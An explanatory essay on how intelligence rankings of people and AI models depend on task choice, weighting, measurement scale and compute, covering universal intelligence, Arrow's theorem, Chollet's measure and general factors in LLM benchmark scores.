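# Ranking Intelligence by Task Performance, and What More Hardware Does to the Ranking

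## What it means to rank minds by the tasks they perform

Intelligence tests, school exams and AI benchmarks all work in roughly the same way. An examiner picks tasks, scores each contestant on all of them, and combines the scores into a single number. People then use the number to say that one mind is smarter than another. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century, and AI developers now do it with machines, often comparing them with people on the same chart. How well the number supports such a comparison depends on which tasks the examiner picked, how the examiner combined the scores, and how much computing power each contestant had.

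Many recent claims about AI specify how much smarter than humans it could become. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubted that people could keep control of a superintelligence (an AI beyond human ability) that was "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Elon Musk expects AI to exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in about five years, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*. Philosophers use similar language. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human".

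Such phrases have also begun to matter for policy. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, propose that AI developers agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they do not say what the first limit should be. Choosing one would be hard without first settling what is being compared when a machine is called smarter than a person.

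### Dominance and weightings

A *task suite* is the set of tasks on which an examiner scores agents, which may be people, programs or teams. A *weighting* sets how much each task counts towards the overall score. Agent A *dominates* agent B if A does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. *Compute* is the number of calculations used to train a system (training compute) or to run it on a task (inference compute). An agent's description should include its compute budget, since the same program may score differently with a larger one. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), a new test for language models, therefore treats each agent as a pair consisting of a model and its budget.

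Suppose three agents take a suite of three tasks, each worth up to 100 points.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Overall, equal weights | Overall, task 3 counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 30 | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 70 | 63.3 | 65.0 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 20 | 40.0 | 35.0 |

With equal weights, A leads B. If the third task counts for half, B leads A, though neither agent has changed. If the first two tasks share the remaining weight equally, B leads once the third task's share passes 5/13, or about 38%.

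C comes last under every weighting, because A and B both dominate it. An overall score is a weighted sum of task scores, and weights are never negative, so an agent that scores higher on every task must have the higher overall score. But if B beats A on even one task, an examiner can put B ahead by giving that task enough weight. Dominance therefore determines the part of a ranking that is the same under every weighting (leaving aside those that give some task no weight), and the rest depends on the weights the examiner chooses.

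An examiner who never mentions weights still sets them by choosing the tasks. If a fourth task closely resembles the third, the agents might again score 30, 70 and 20 on it. With all four tasks counted equally, A now gets 57.5 and B gets 65, the same as when the third task counted for half. In *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, Vaintrob makes this complaint about real benchmarks, describing the typical one as a grab-bag of tasks whose selection and weights are often subjective. One of Vaintrob's examples is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems grouped into tiers of difficulty. One version of Google's Gemini 3 seemed to solve about 40% of the lower-tier problems and 20% of the top-tier ones, while another seemed to solve about 60% and 5%. Neither version did better on both, so which is "better at maths" depends on how much the hardest problems count.

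To measure something, as Perrier (2025) explains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, is to map things in the world onto numbers so that a relation among the things, such as "at least as capable as", matches the relation "at least as large as" among the numbers. Any two numbers can be ordered, but dominance leaves A and B unordered, so giving each mind a single number cannot reproduce dominance. The order of A and B has to come from the weighting. Some critics, including Kevin Kelly on his blog The Technium, reject altogether the idea of intelligence as a ladder or a loudness level.

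Common definitions of superintelligence avoid the problem by requiring something close to dominance. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of a machine that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". The word "essentially" in the newer definition allows exceptions. If some person still wins on even one task, the AI is not dominant, and some weighting of the tasks puts that person ahead. That weighting may be absurd, counting almost nothing except that task, but calling it absurd already assumes a view about which tasks matter.

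The ranking also depends on which humans AI is compared with. Thorstad's formulation uses the average human, while the petition uses every human individually. The MIT professor Max Tegmark, interviewed by CBS News, imagines AIs that are smarter than all eight billion people together. Musk's "sum of human intelligence" goes furthest, since it assumes that intelligence adds up across people the way weight does. That is nearly true for counting ballots, which a thousand clerks can do about a thousand times as fast as one, but a thousand weak mathematicians may get no further with a hard proof than the best of them would alone. Even a modest benchmark like "human-level" needs a sample of humans, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that large school surveys such as PISA and TIMSS underrepresent the world's variation in education, which can make the human baseline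 inaccurate.

### When "ten times smarter" means something

If everyone agreed on the suite and the weighting, the ranking would be settled, but a ranking alone can't show that one mind is "ten times smarter" than another. Whether scores can show this depends on the type of scale they use. The psychologist S. S. Stevens published the standard classification of scales in 1946.

An *ordinal scale* shows only which of two things is greater. On an *interval scale*, equal differences in the number also mean equal differences in the thing measured. A *ratio scale* has a true zero as well, so that "twice as much" makes sense. For example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises stay equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. The ratio of those two temperatures is 1.36 in Fahrenheit and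 about 1.04 in kelvin, and only the kelvin ratio is meaningful, because kelvin starts from absolute zero. Stevens put raw exam scores on the ordinal scale, with street numbers and the hardness of minerals, in the classification that *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces. On that classification, even equal differences between scores may not mean equal differences in what the exam measures.

The types of scale differ in which changes of units they allow. On a ratio scale, one may only multiply by a positive constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. On an interval scale, one may also add a constant. On an ordinal scale, any change that preserves the order is allowed. In *Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, Hand (1996) recounts Stevens's view that one should use only statistics that lead to the same conclusions in any of the allowed units.

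An order-preserving change of units keeps every agent's rank but can greatly change the shape of a trend. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this point in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Using a measure that grows in a straight line as an exponent produces a measure that grows exponentially, and taking the logarithm of an exponentially growing measure produces a straight line. For example, a system that scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive years scores 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 if the examiner reports two to the power of the old score. A chart of the new scores would show explosive rather than steady progress, although both sets of scores contain the same information.

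Felten's remedy was to look for the most natural measure of each task, and for chess he chose the official ratings. A reader, Sami Liedes, objected that we can only rank intelligences from worse to better, so any numbers attached to them are arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably right for chess, but replied that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of pictures an image recognition system gets wrong.

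That reply works for errors. I don't think it carries over to ability.

If one student scores 50% on a mathematics test and another scores 75%, the second has 1.5 times as many right answers and the first has twice as many wrong ones. Neither ratio measures how much better the second student is at mathematics. Lewis (2026) concludes more generally in *General capability* that claims about AI improving exponentially, or slowing down, need an interval scale of capability, and that nobody has such a scale.

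OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, has the same ambiguity. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how well a language model predicts text, and a perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. When perplexity improves from 8 to 4 to 2, it halves each time. Researchers often use its logarithm instead, which in base 2 falls in equal steps from 3 to 2 to 1. Changing the units doesn't affect a threshold, because a perplexity of 4 marks the same performance as a log-perplexity of 2, but a rule about how *far* a machine may exceed people has to specify the units.

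Changing the units of the marks before combining the tasks can even change the ranking. If the three agents' marks on each task are only ordinal, an examiner may just as well average their logarithms, which amounts to taking the geometric mean. With equal weights, A now gets 60.0, B gets 63.2 and C gets 36.8, so B leads and C is still last. An order-preserving change to the *overall* score never affects the ranking, but the same kind of change made task by task can, although neither affects which agents dominate others.

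Hernández-Orallo has tried to build a true ratio scale. The examinee sees the start of a sequence and must continue it. To measure an item's difficulty, a small reference model is given a hint that lets it find the continuation. The difficulty, in bits, is the smallest possible sum of the hint's length and the logarithm of the number of steps the reference model then takes. An examinee's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. If this is a ratio scale, swapping one reference model for another should only multiply all the abilities by a constant, as in converting kelvin to rankine (which both start at absolute zero), without adding an offset, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Across twelve language models and three reference models, the fitted offsets were +7, +1 and −3 bits, all statistically compatible with zero.

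This evidence is encouraging but limited. The test covers only sequences. Also, two of the twelve models have abilities near zero with any reference model, which helps the fitted lines pass through the origin. Without those two models, the offsets are still compatible with zero, but their margins of error are wider.

Even with a sound ratio scale, "times smarter" would be ambiguous. The fitted curves put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 160 bits and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 87, so Sol is 1.8 times as able, measured in bits. But each extra bit of difficulty doubles the work that a blind search for the answer might need, so the same 73-bit gap is a factor of about 10^22 in search work.

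"Ten times" has a clear meaning when the quantity has its own units, as in ten times as fast, a tenth of the cost, or a tenth of the errors. Vaintrob has fewer concerns about measures of this kind, such as how much faster people work with an AI's help or how much profit an AI agent makes. Someone who calls a machine ten times smarter should be able to name one such measure.

### Three meanings of "the top of intelligence"

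People who ask whether humans are near the top of intelligence may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean the best mind that exists. This depends on which minds exist so far, and there may be no single best one. In the three-agent example, no agent dominates A or B, so each is best under some weighting.

They may instead mean *optimal performance*, the best result that any agent could achieve on the given tasks. In Felten's words, "you can't get better than perfect". Two competent adults always draw at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence could not play better. The optimum may be less than a full score. For example, nobody can expect to call more than half of a series of fair coin flips correctly. Some scales have no upper end, including Hernández-Orallo's, which runs from zero to infinity.

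They may instead mean the best performance that hardware allows. Even when a perfect answer exists, finding it can take more calculation than anyone can pay for, or more than any physically possible machine could carry out. Only the first of these limits rises when computing gets cheaper.

The answer may differ for each meaning. In noughts and crosses, people are at the top in all three. Before calculating machines, the fastest human calculator was the best in existence at long multiplication and often got every digit right, but was far slower than cheap hardware would later be. Hernández-Orallo's test separates the meanings for today's machines. Its hardest item is rated at 380 bits, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the trial, succeeds less than one time in three at 190. Every item has a known right answer because the test's generator starts from the rule and derives the sequence,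 so a perfect score exists, and the best contestant falls well short of it. A blind search at 380 bits could take around 10^114 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Affordable hardware could therefore solve such an item only if some solver can find a much better method than blind search, and an examiner can write the item without knowing whether such a method exists.

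## What theory says about scoring a mind across all tasks

If a ranking depends on which tasks the examiner picks, one solution is to use all of them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) tried this by turning an informal definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", into a formula whose tasks are all the environments a computer could simulate. But the examiner still has to decide how much each task counts, and most of the later criticism concerns that decision.

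### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each right guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. A smarter player also keeps track of the results, in case the coins are biased. An examiner can write almost any game, puzzle or job as an environment. The agent's score in an environment is its expected total reward there, and Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total never exceeds 1.

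There are infinitely many such environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total weight infinite. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and point out that ordinary intelligence tests already rely on it. On such a test, the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

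Their measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a given object on some fixed computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. For an environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

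Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and the sum runs over all the admitted environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that needs a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10 bits. Simple doesn't mean easy here. The rules of chess fit on a page, but playing well is hard, while an intricate environment is easy if it pays the full reward whatever the agent does.

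Legg and Hutter illustrate the formula with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue plays chess superbly but fails in almost all other environments. They compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. 90% of the time the learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a great many simple environments. Deep Blue still does better at chess, so which agent ranks higher depends on how the formula weights the environments.

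AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, gets the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by 2^(−K) and by how well it predicted that experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Υ is a sum of expected rewards with the same starting weights, so AIXI's choices maximise it. No computer can run AIXI, because finding K requires knowing which of the shorter programs will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can always work this out.

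AIXI represents optimal performance with no limit on hardware. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing power out of their definition of intelligence. An impossibly large table of ready-made answers would get full credit if the answers were good. Legg and Hutter also point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. On this view, extra compute can raise an agent's score and never counts against it.

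### How much depends on the reference machine

The value of K depends on which computer runs the programs, but the difference is limited. If a 10-bit program lets one machine imitate another, switching to the imitating machine raises no object's complexity by more than 10 bits. This makes the choice of machine almost harmless in the theory of prediction, because switching machines changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*).

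An intelligence score is more fragile, because K is in the exponent. If each machine can imitate the other with a 10-bit program, switching machines can make one environment count a thousand times as much as before and another a thousandth as much. This can reverse the order of two agents.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proved how far this can go. Choose any environment μ and any small margin ε. As Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, restates the result, there is then a reference machine on which every agent's universal intelligence satisfies

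V(π, μ) / 2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ) / 2 + ε

One way to get such a machine is to reserve a one-bit program for the chosen environment, which gives it a weight of one half, and to make every other program so long that the other weights sum to less than ε. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue now ranks near the top and the basic learner far below it. The suite still contains every computable environment, but the score depends almost entirely on chess.

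A single environment can also be a poor test. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proved that if nothing in an environment happens by chance, as in chess against a program that always answers the same moves in the same way, every agent has a double that ignores everything it observes, plays back a fixed list of actions, and earns exactly the same total. But if environments can involve chance, then according to Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, any measure that averages performance across environments equals performance in one particular environment, up to a constant factor and under weak technical conditions. Such an environment could begin with a lottery that draws each ordinary environment with probability proportional to its weight. An agent's expected reward there is its weighted average over them all,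 so choosing weights for all tasks amounts to choosing one elaborate task.

Leike and Hutter used a similar construction to show that AIXI can score almost 0. Suppose AIXI, built on one reference machine, would take action *a* first. An environment could then give no reward ever if the first action is *a*, and full reward forever if it is anything else. If agents are scored on a different machine that gives nearly all the weight to this environment, AIXI scores almost 0, while any agent that starts differently scores almost 1. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some machine puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum.

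A bad machine can damage AIXI's behaviour as well as its score. Leike and Hutter describe one that makes AIXI expect zero reward forever if it departs from some fixed policy. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and never tries anything that would prove the expectation of zero reward wrong. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI does the same, and does worse than an agent that guesses by tossing a coin.

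Another of their theorems, which matters more for rankings in general, states that no agent dominates any other in the class of all computable environments. The proof starts from the first situation in which two agents act differently and one of them gains by it. It then constructs an environment that leads both agents into that situation, rewards the choice of the agent that had been losing, and gives the other no reward from then on, so the losing agent does better there.

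When the suite includes every computable environment, dominance no longer ranks any mind above another, and the order depends entirely on the weights given to the environments. Adding tasks was meant to make the ranking less dependent on the examiner's choices, but in this extreme case it makes the ranking more dependent on them.

Legg and Hutter recognized in 2007 that the choice of reference machine could affect the order of agents. They suggested allowing only simple machines, such as those with few internal states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and said that the order of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

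Making this precise has proved difficult. A rule that accepts a machine only if it and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs could still admit Leike and Hutter's bad machine. If AIXI abandons the fixed policy only when the promised reward falls below one in a thousand, the bad machine needs just 10 extra bits to imitate the good one. The number of extra bits the good machine needs to imitate the bad one depends mainly on the length of the policy's description, and "do nothing" has a very short description. The rule also requires a standard machine, so one still has to be chosen. Markus Müller looked for a natural average over all machines, based on how easily each imitates the others, and found that no such average exists.

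These proofs show that bad machines exist, but not that two simple machines would disagree about any agents of practical interest. Legg and Hutter expect that they would agree, but don't prove it. A little evidence from narrower suites supports their view. Hernández-Orallo's sequence test gave compatible results with three reference models, though it avoids much of the problem by using only one kind of task.

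### The weight on simple environments

Alexander also objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on a machine.

The figure of 100 depends on the machine. For any length you choose, Leike and Hutter describe a machine that has no programs shorter than that. But a version of the complaint holds for every machine. The weights add up to at most 1, so some finite list of environments carries 99% of the total weight, and the infinitely many others share the remaining 1%. A score over all tasks is therefore nearly the same as a score over that finite list, and nobody has seen the list.

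Failing completely in any one environment of 100 bits lowers an agent's score by less than 10^(−30). Most jobs that people do would probably take far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent could be hopeless at any one of them with almost no effect on its score. Legg and Hutter would answer that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, and so would be useful. This is plausible if skills carry over, since an agent that fails at one complex job probably fails at others like it. But their own discussion shows that the score only loosely follows what people usually mean by intelligence. They couldn't say how well a human would do, and thought that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses.

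An agent can also score well without learning. In Leike and Hutter's version of the measure, later rewards count for less, so an agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing a table of what AIXI would do over a long enough initial period. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result because they care only about how well an agent performs. Someone who thinks of intelligence as the ability to handle what one has not prepared for will find it harder to accept.

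### No free lunch

Some critics have argued that no agent can be good at everything, citing a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In the theorem, a problem is any assignment of scores from a finite set to a finite set of candidate solutions. A search method tries candidates one at a time, without repeats, and may use the scores so far to choose the next one. If all problems are equally likely, every method has the same probability of producing any given sequence of scores after a given number of tries. All methods therefore do equally well on average, by any measure of success that depends only on those scores.

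An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher who opens any two boxes finds at least one prize in six of the eight. Using the first result to choose the second box makes no difference, because four arrangements are still possible and each unopened box holds a prize in exactly two of them. The theorem is about the number of tries, not the amount of calculation, so better hardware helps in this setting only by allowing more tries.

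Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence, which doesn't weight environments equally. They add that a more general theorem might limit what *computable* agents can score, but they knew of none.

Real problems don't seem to be drawn from all possible problems with equal probability either. There are 2^1000 possible tables of 1,000 yes-or-no entries but fewer than 2^980 programs shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one table in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself. An average over all problems is therefore mostly an average over noise. Problems people want solved usually have some pattern, such as nearby candidates having similar scores, and a method that exploits the pattern can beat one that doesn't.

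Real problems are more orderly than noise, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem makes general intelligence impossible. But this orderliness doesn't justify any particular set of weights, and it is no reason to think that 2^(−K) describes how often problems come up or how much they matter.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An examiner might try to avoid weights by using only the order in which agents finish on each task, but ranking by majority can then produce a cycle. Suppose agents P, Q and R finish in the order P, Q, R on the first task, Q, R, P on the second, and R, P, Q on the third. Then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each on two tasks out of three.

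The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every method of this kind runs into some such trouble. His subject was elections, in which each voter ranks the candidates and a rule combines the rankings into one. Tasks can take the place of voters, and agents the place of candidates. With at least three agents and a finite number of tasks, Arrow's theorem rules out any method that always produces a consistent overall ranking, whatever the orders on the separate tasks, and also meets three conditions:

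- *Unanimity*: if one agent beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- *Independence*: the overall order of two agents depends only on their order on each task.
- *No dictator*: no single task decides every comparison on its own.

Alexander applies Arrow's theorem a little differently, treating each environment as a voter that ranks one agent as more intelligent than the other or the two as equal. With infinitely many environments, a known extension of the theorem allows rules that meet all the conditions. Such a rule specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win the vote. But logicians have proved that nobody can write down an example of a rule that avoids a dictator, and Alexander describes the method as purely theoretical. It also requires infinitely many environments, so an examiner with a finite suite can't use it.

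Averaging scores gives a consistent ranking, meets the unanimity condition and has no dictator, so it must violate Arrow's independence condition. In the earlier example, A led B by 66.7 to 63.3 with equal weights. If B's third score rises from 70 to 90, B's average becomes 70 and B leads, even though A still beats B on the first two tasks and loses on the third. The average depends on how much an agent wins by, which the independence condition forbids.

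Using the size of score differences is reasonable only if that size means something. Averaging assumes that ten points on one task are worth ten points on another, so it needs a way to convert scores between tasks as well as an interval scale within each. Legg and Hutter make the conversion by capping the total reward in every environment at 1. Alexander distrusts any such conversion because every environment has a twin that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large. Alexander's method therefore counts a huge win the same as a tiny one.

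Averages of raw scores keep a weaker kind of independence. The order of A and B depends only on their own scores, so a new contestant can't change it. Averages of *ranks* lack this independence. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and loses on a third. A's average rank is then 4/3, which is better than B's 5/3. If two newcomers finish behind both of them on the first two tasks and between B and A on the third, A's average rank worsens to 2 while B's stays at 5/3. Adding the newcomers therefore puts B ahead of A.

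### Chollet's alternative

All the measures so far score how well an agent does. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. For each task, his measure compares how far the system had to generalize beyond its existing knowledge with how much built-in knowledge and experience it used. If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after 100 games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

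Chollet's measure gives little credit to a system that already has the answers, such as one that looks them up in a stored table. Universal intelligence also rewards fast learning, since an agent that learns slowly misses early rewards, but it makes no deduction for what the agent knew beforehand. Chollet's measure counts information rather than computation, so a system that thinks for a year about each example can look very efficient.

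But the new measure is still an average over tasks. Suppose one system needs 100 examples to learn a board game and 10,000 to learn to recognise birdsong, while another needs 10,000 for the game and 100 for the birdsong. Which one learns more efficiently overall depends on how much weight each skill gets. Chollet accepts this. His definition applies to a chosen range of tasks, and his formula weights each one. He recommends the range in which people operate, with built-in knowledge like that of humans. This is a sensible way to compare machines with people, but it measures human-like learning.

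### Is every weighting arbitrary?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) conclude that searching for a single scale of intelligence is a mistake. They reject the "linear model," which places every intelligent being, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. Forecasts of an exponential rise in intelligence depend on this model because they require a single quantity to plot over time.

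Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's starting point, but they draw the opposite conclusion. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort them into types or to weight the types. One model can give a system an overall score of 3.56 while an equally plausible model gives it a very different score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think Chollet's distinction between accumulated skill and the ability to adapt helps, because these are different capacities that also need to be weighed against each other.

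Using human abilities as the standard doesn't settle how to weight the tasks either. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and their plans would fail almost at once in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others, with errors that few humans would make. They compare image-recognition programs fooled by changes people can't see with people fooled by optical illusions, and argue that neither kind of error proves a lack of general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

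Leike and Hutter's argument works well against a single score meant to hold for every purpose, but less well against comparisons between particular agents. If one agent does at least as well as another on every task in an agreed suite, and better on some, it ranks higher under any positive weighting of the tasks. Their theorem shows that no agent can have this advantage over another across all computable environments, but the proof uses environments designed only to reward one agent's choice and punish the other's. Leaving those environments out is still a choice by the examiner, but one that few people would dispute.

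Full dominance isn't always necessary to rank one agent above another. In the three-agent example, people who disagree about the exact weights can still agree that A is ahead of B, as long as they all give the third task less than about 38% of the total weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on this kind of agreement when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The result is a partial ranking, in which some pairs of agents have a clear order and others don't. Their argument also doesn't rule out a machine that beats people at every task on a broad suite. They think such a machine is unlikely, but that is a prediction about how uneven AI's abilities will be, and it doesn't follow from the lack of a correct weighting.

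A purpose can also justify a weighting. For example, a translation agency might be choosing between two programs. The first makes errors that cost £2 per contract and £10 per advertisement, and the second makes errors that cost £5 per contract and £1 per advertisement. If the agency handles 700 contracts and 300 advertisements a month, errors cost £4,400 with the first program and £3,800 with the second, so the second is better. With 900 contracts and 100 advertisements, the first is better, at £2,800 against £4,600. The ranking switches when contracts make up 75% of the work. These weights aren't arbitrary, because they come from the agency's orders. Measuring errors in money also puts both tasks on a common scale, which averaging requires.

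Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept this example. They write that general intelligence is "always relative to the range of goals and environments of interest", and the agency has said which ones interest it. Their claim is strongest if it means that no weighting is correct independent of a purpose. Nothing in the theory contradicts that, and the problem with reference machines supports it, because even a purely mathematical weighting depends on which reference machine is chosen.

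How much the choice of weighting matters also depends on the agents. If those that do well on one task nearly always do well on the others, most weightings will give nearly the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. Measuring the strength of these correlations requires real test scores.

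## What benchmark data show when the set of tasks changes

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. To explain this, he proposed a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or *g*. Statisticians call such a quantity a *general factor*.

To find out how much of the variation in test scores one dimension accounts for, a researcher puts all the tests on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person, called the *first principal component*. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the component's share of the total variance is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k, so ten tests that correlate at 0.44 give a share of about 50%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the share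 in people is typically 40% to 60%, and that general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Two broad sets of tests therefore rank people in nearly the same order, although two individual tests may not.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor could come from overlap between tests rather than from a single general ability. If a mind has 1,000 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 500 of them, any two tests share about 250 skills, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. Both explanations give the same ranking of people, because the ranking depends only on the correlations.

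Language models show the same pattern, usually more strongly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed scores on ten standard benchmarks, while *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity in six domains. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) used small downloadable models and 24 mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. The largest sample comes from an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises.

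| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 | 24 benchmarks | 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

These shares are not directly comparable with the human figure. Most of the samples mix old and new models, and newer models are better at nearly everything, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, so progress over time explains only part of the general factor. *AGC-Bench* similarly removed the part of its creativity scores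 that correlated with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The first factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variance.

Researchers agree less about the remaining factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and text prediction. Ilić and Gignac found a second factor that mixed reading and writing with specialised knowledge. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and that up to three were stronger than random data would produce. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single factor in the public leaderboards of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, plus an overlap between two benchmarks that require a lot of factual knowledge. The first factor appears in every set of tests,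 but the others seem to depend on which tests the researcher included.

Krakauer's second component separates competition mathematics and PhD-level science from school arithmetic and short programming exercises. He also removed the first component from the scores and found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, which he takes as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. Most of this effect follows from removing the component. The five benchmarks count almost equally in it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above average on one benchmark has to be below average on others. With five benchmarks, this alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, including 0.59 between competition mathematics and science and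 0.53 between arithmetic and programming.

The general factor may be weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from late 2024 and 2025. Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm the change.

Benchmarks can be strongly correlated and still rank models differently. The average correlation between the eight benchmarks that Krakauer could compare was 0.82. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 81% of the time. Most of the other 19% will be pairs with similar overall ability, which are often the pairs people most want to compare.

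### Reordering models by changing the tasks

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the ranking of models depends on the choice of tasks. It used the scores of about 55 language models, many of them variants of one basic design, on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark of the time. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and the paper ranked the models on each. Six different models came first in at least one ranking, and the 70 rankings produced almost 60 different combinations of first, second and third place.

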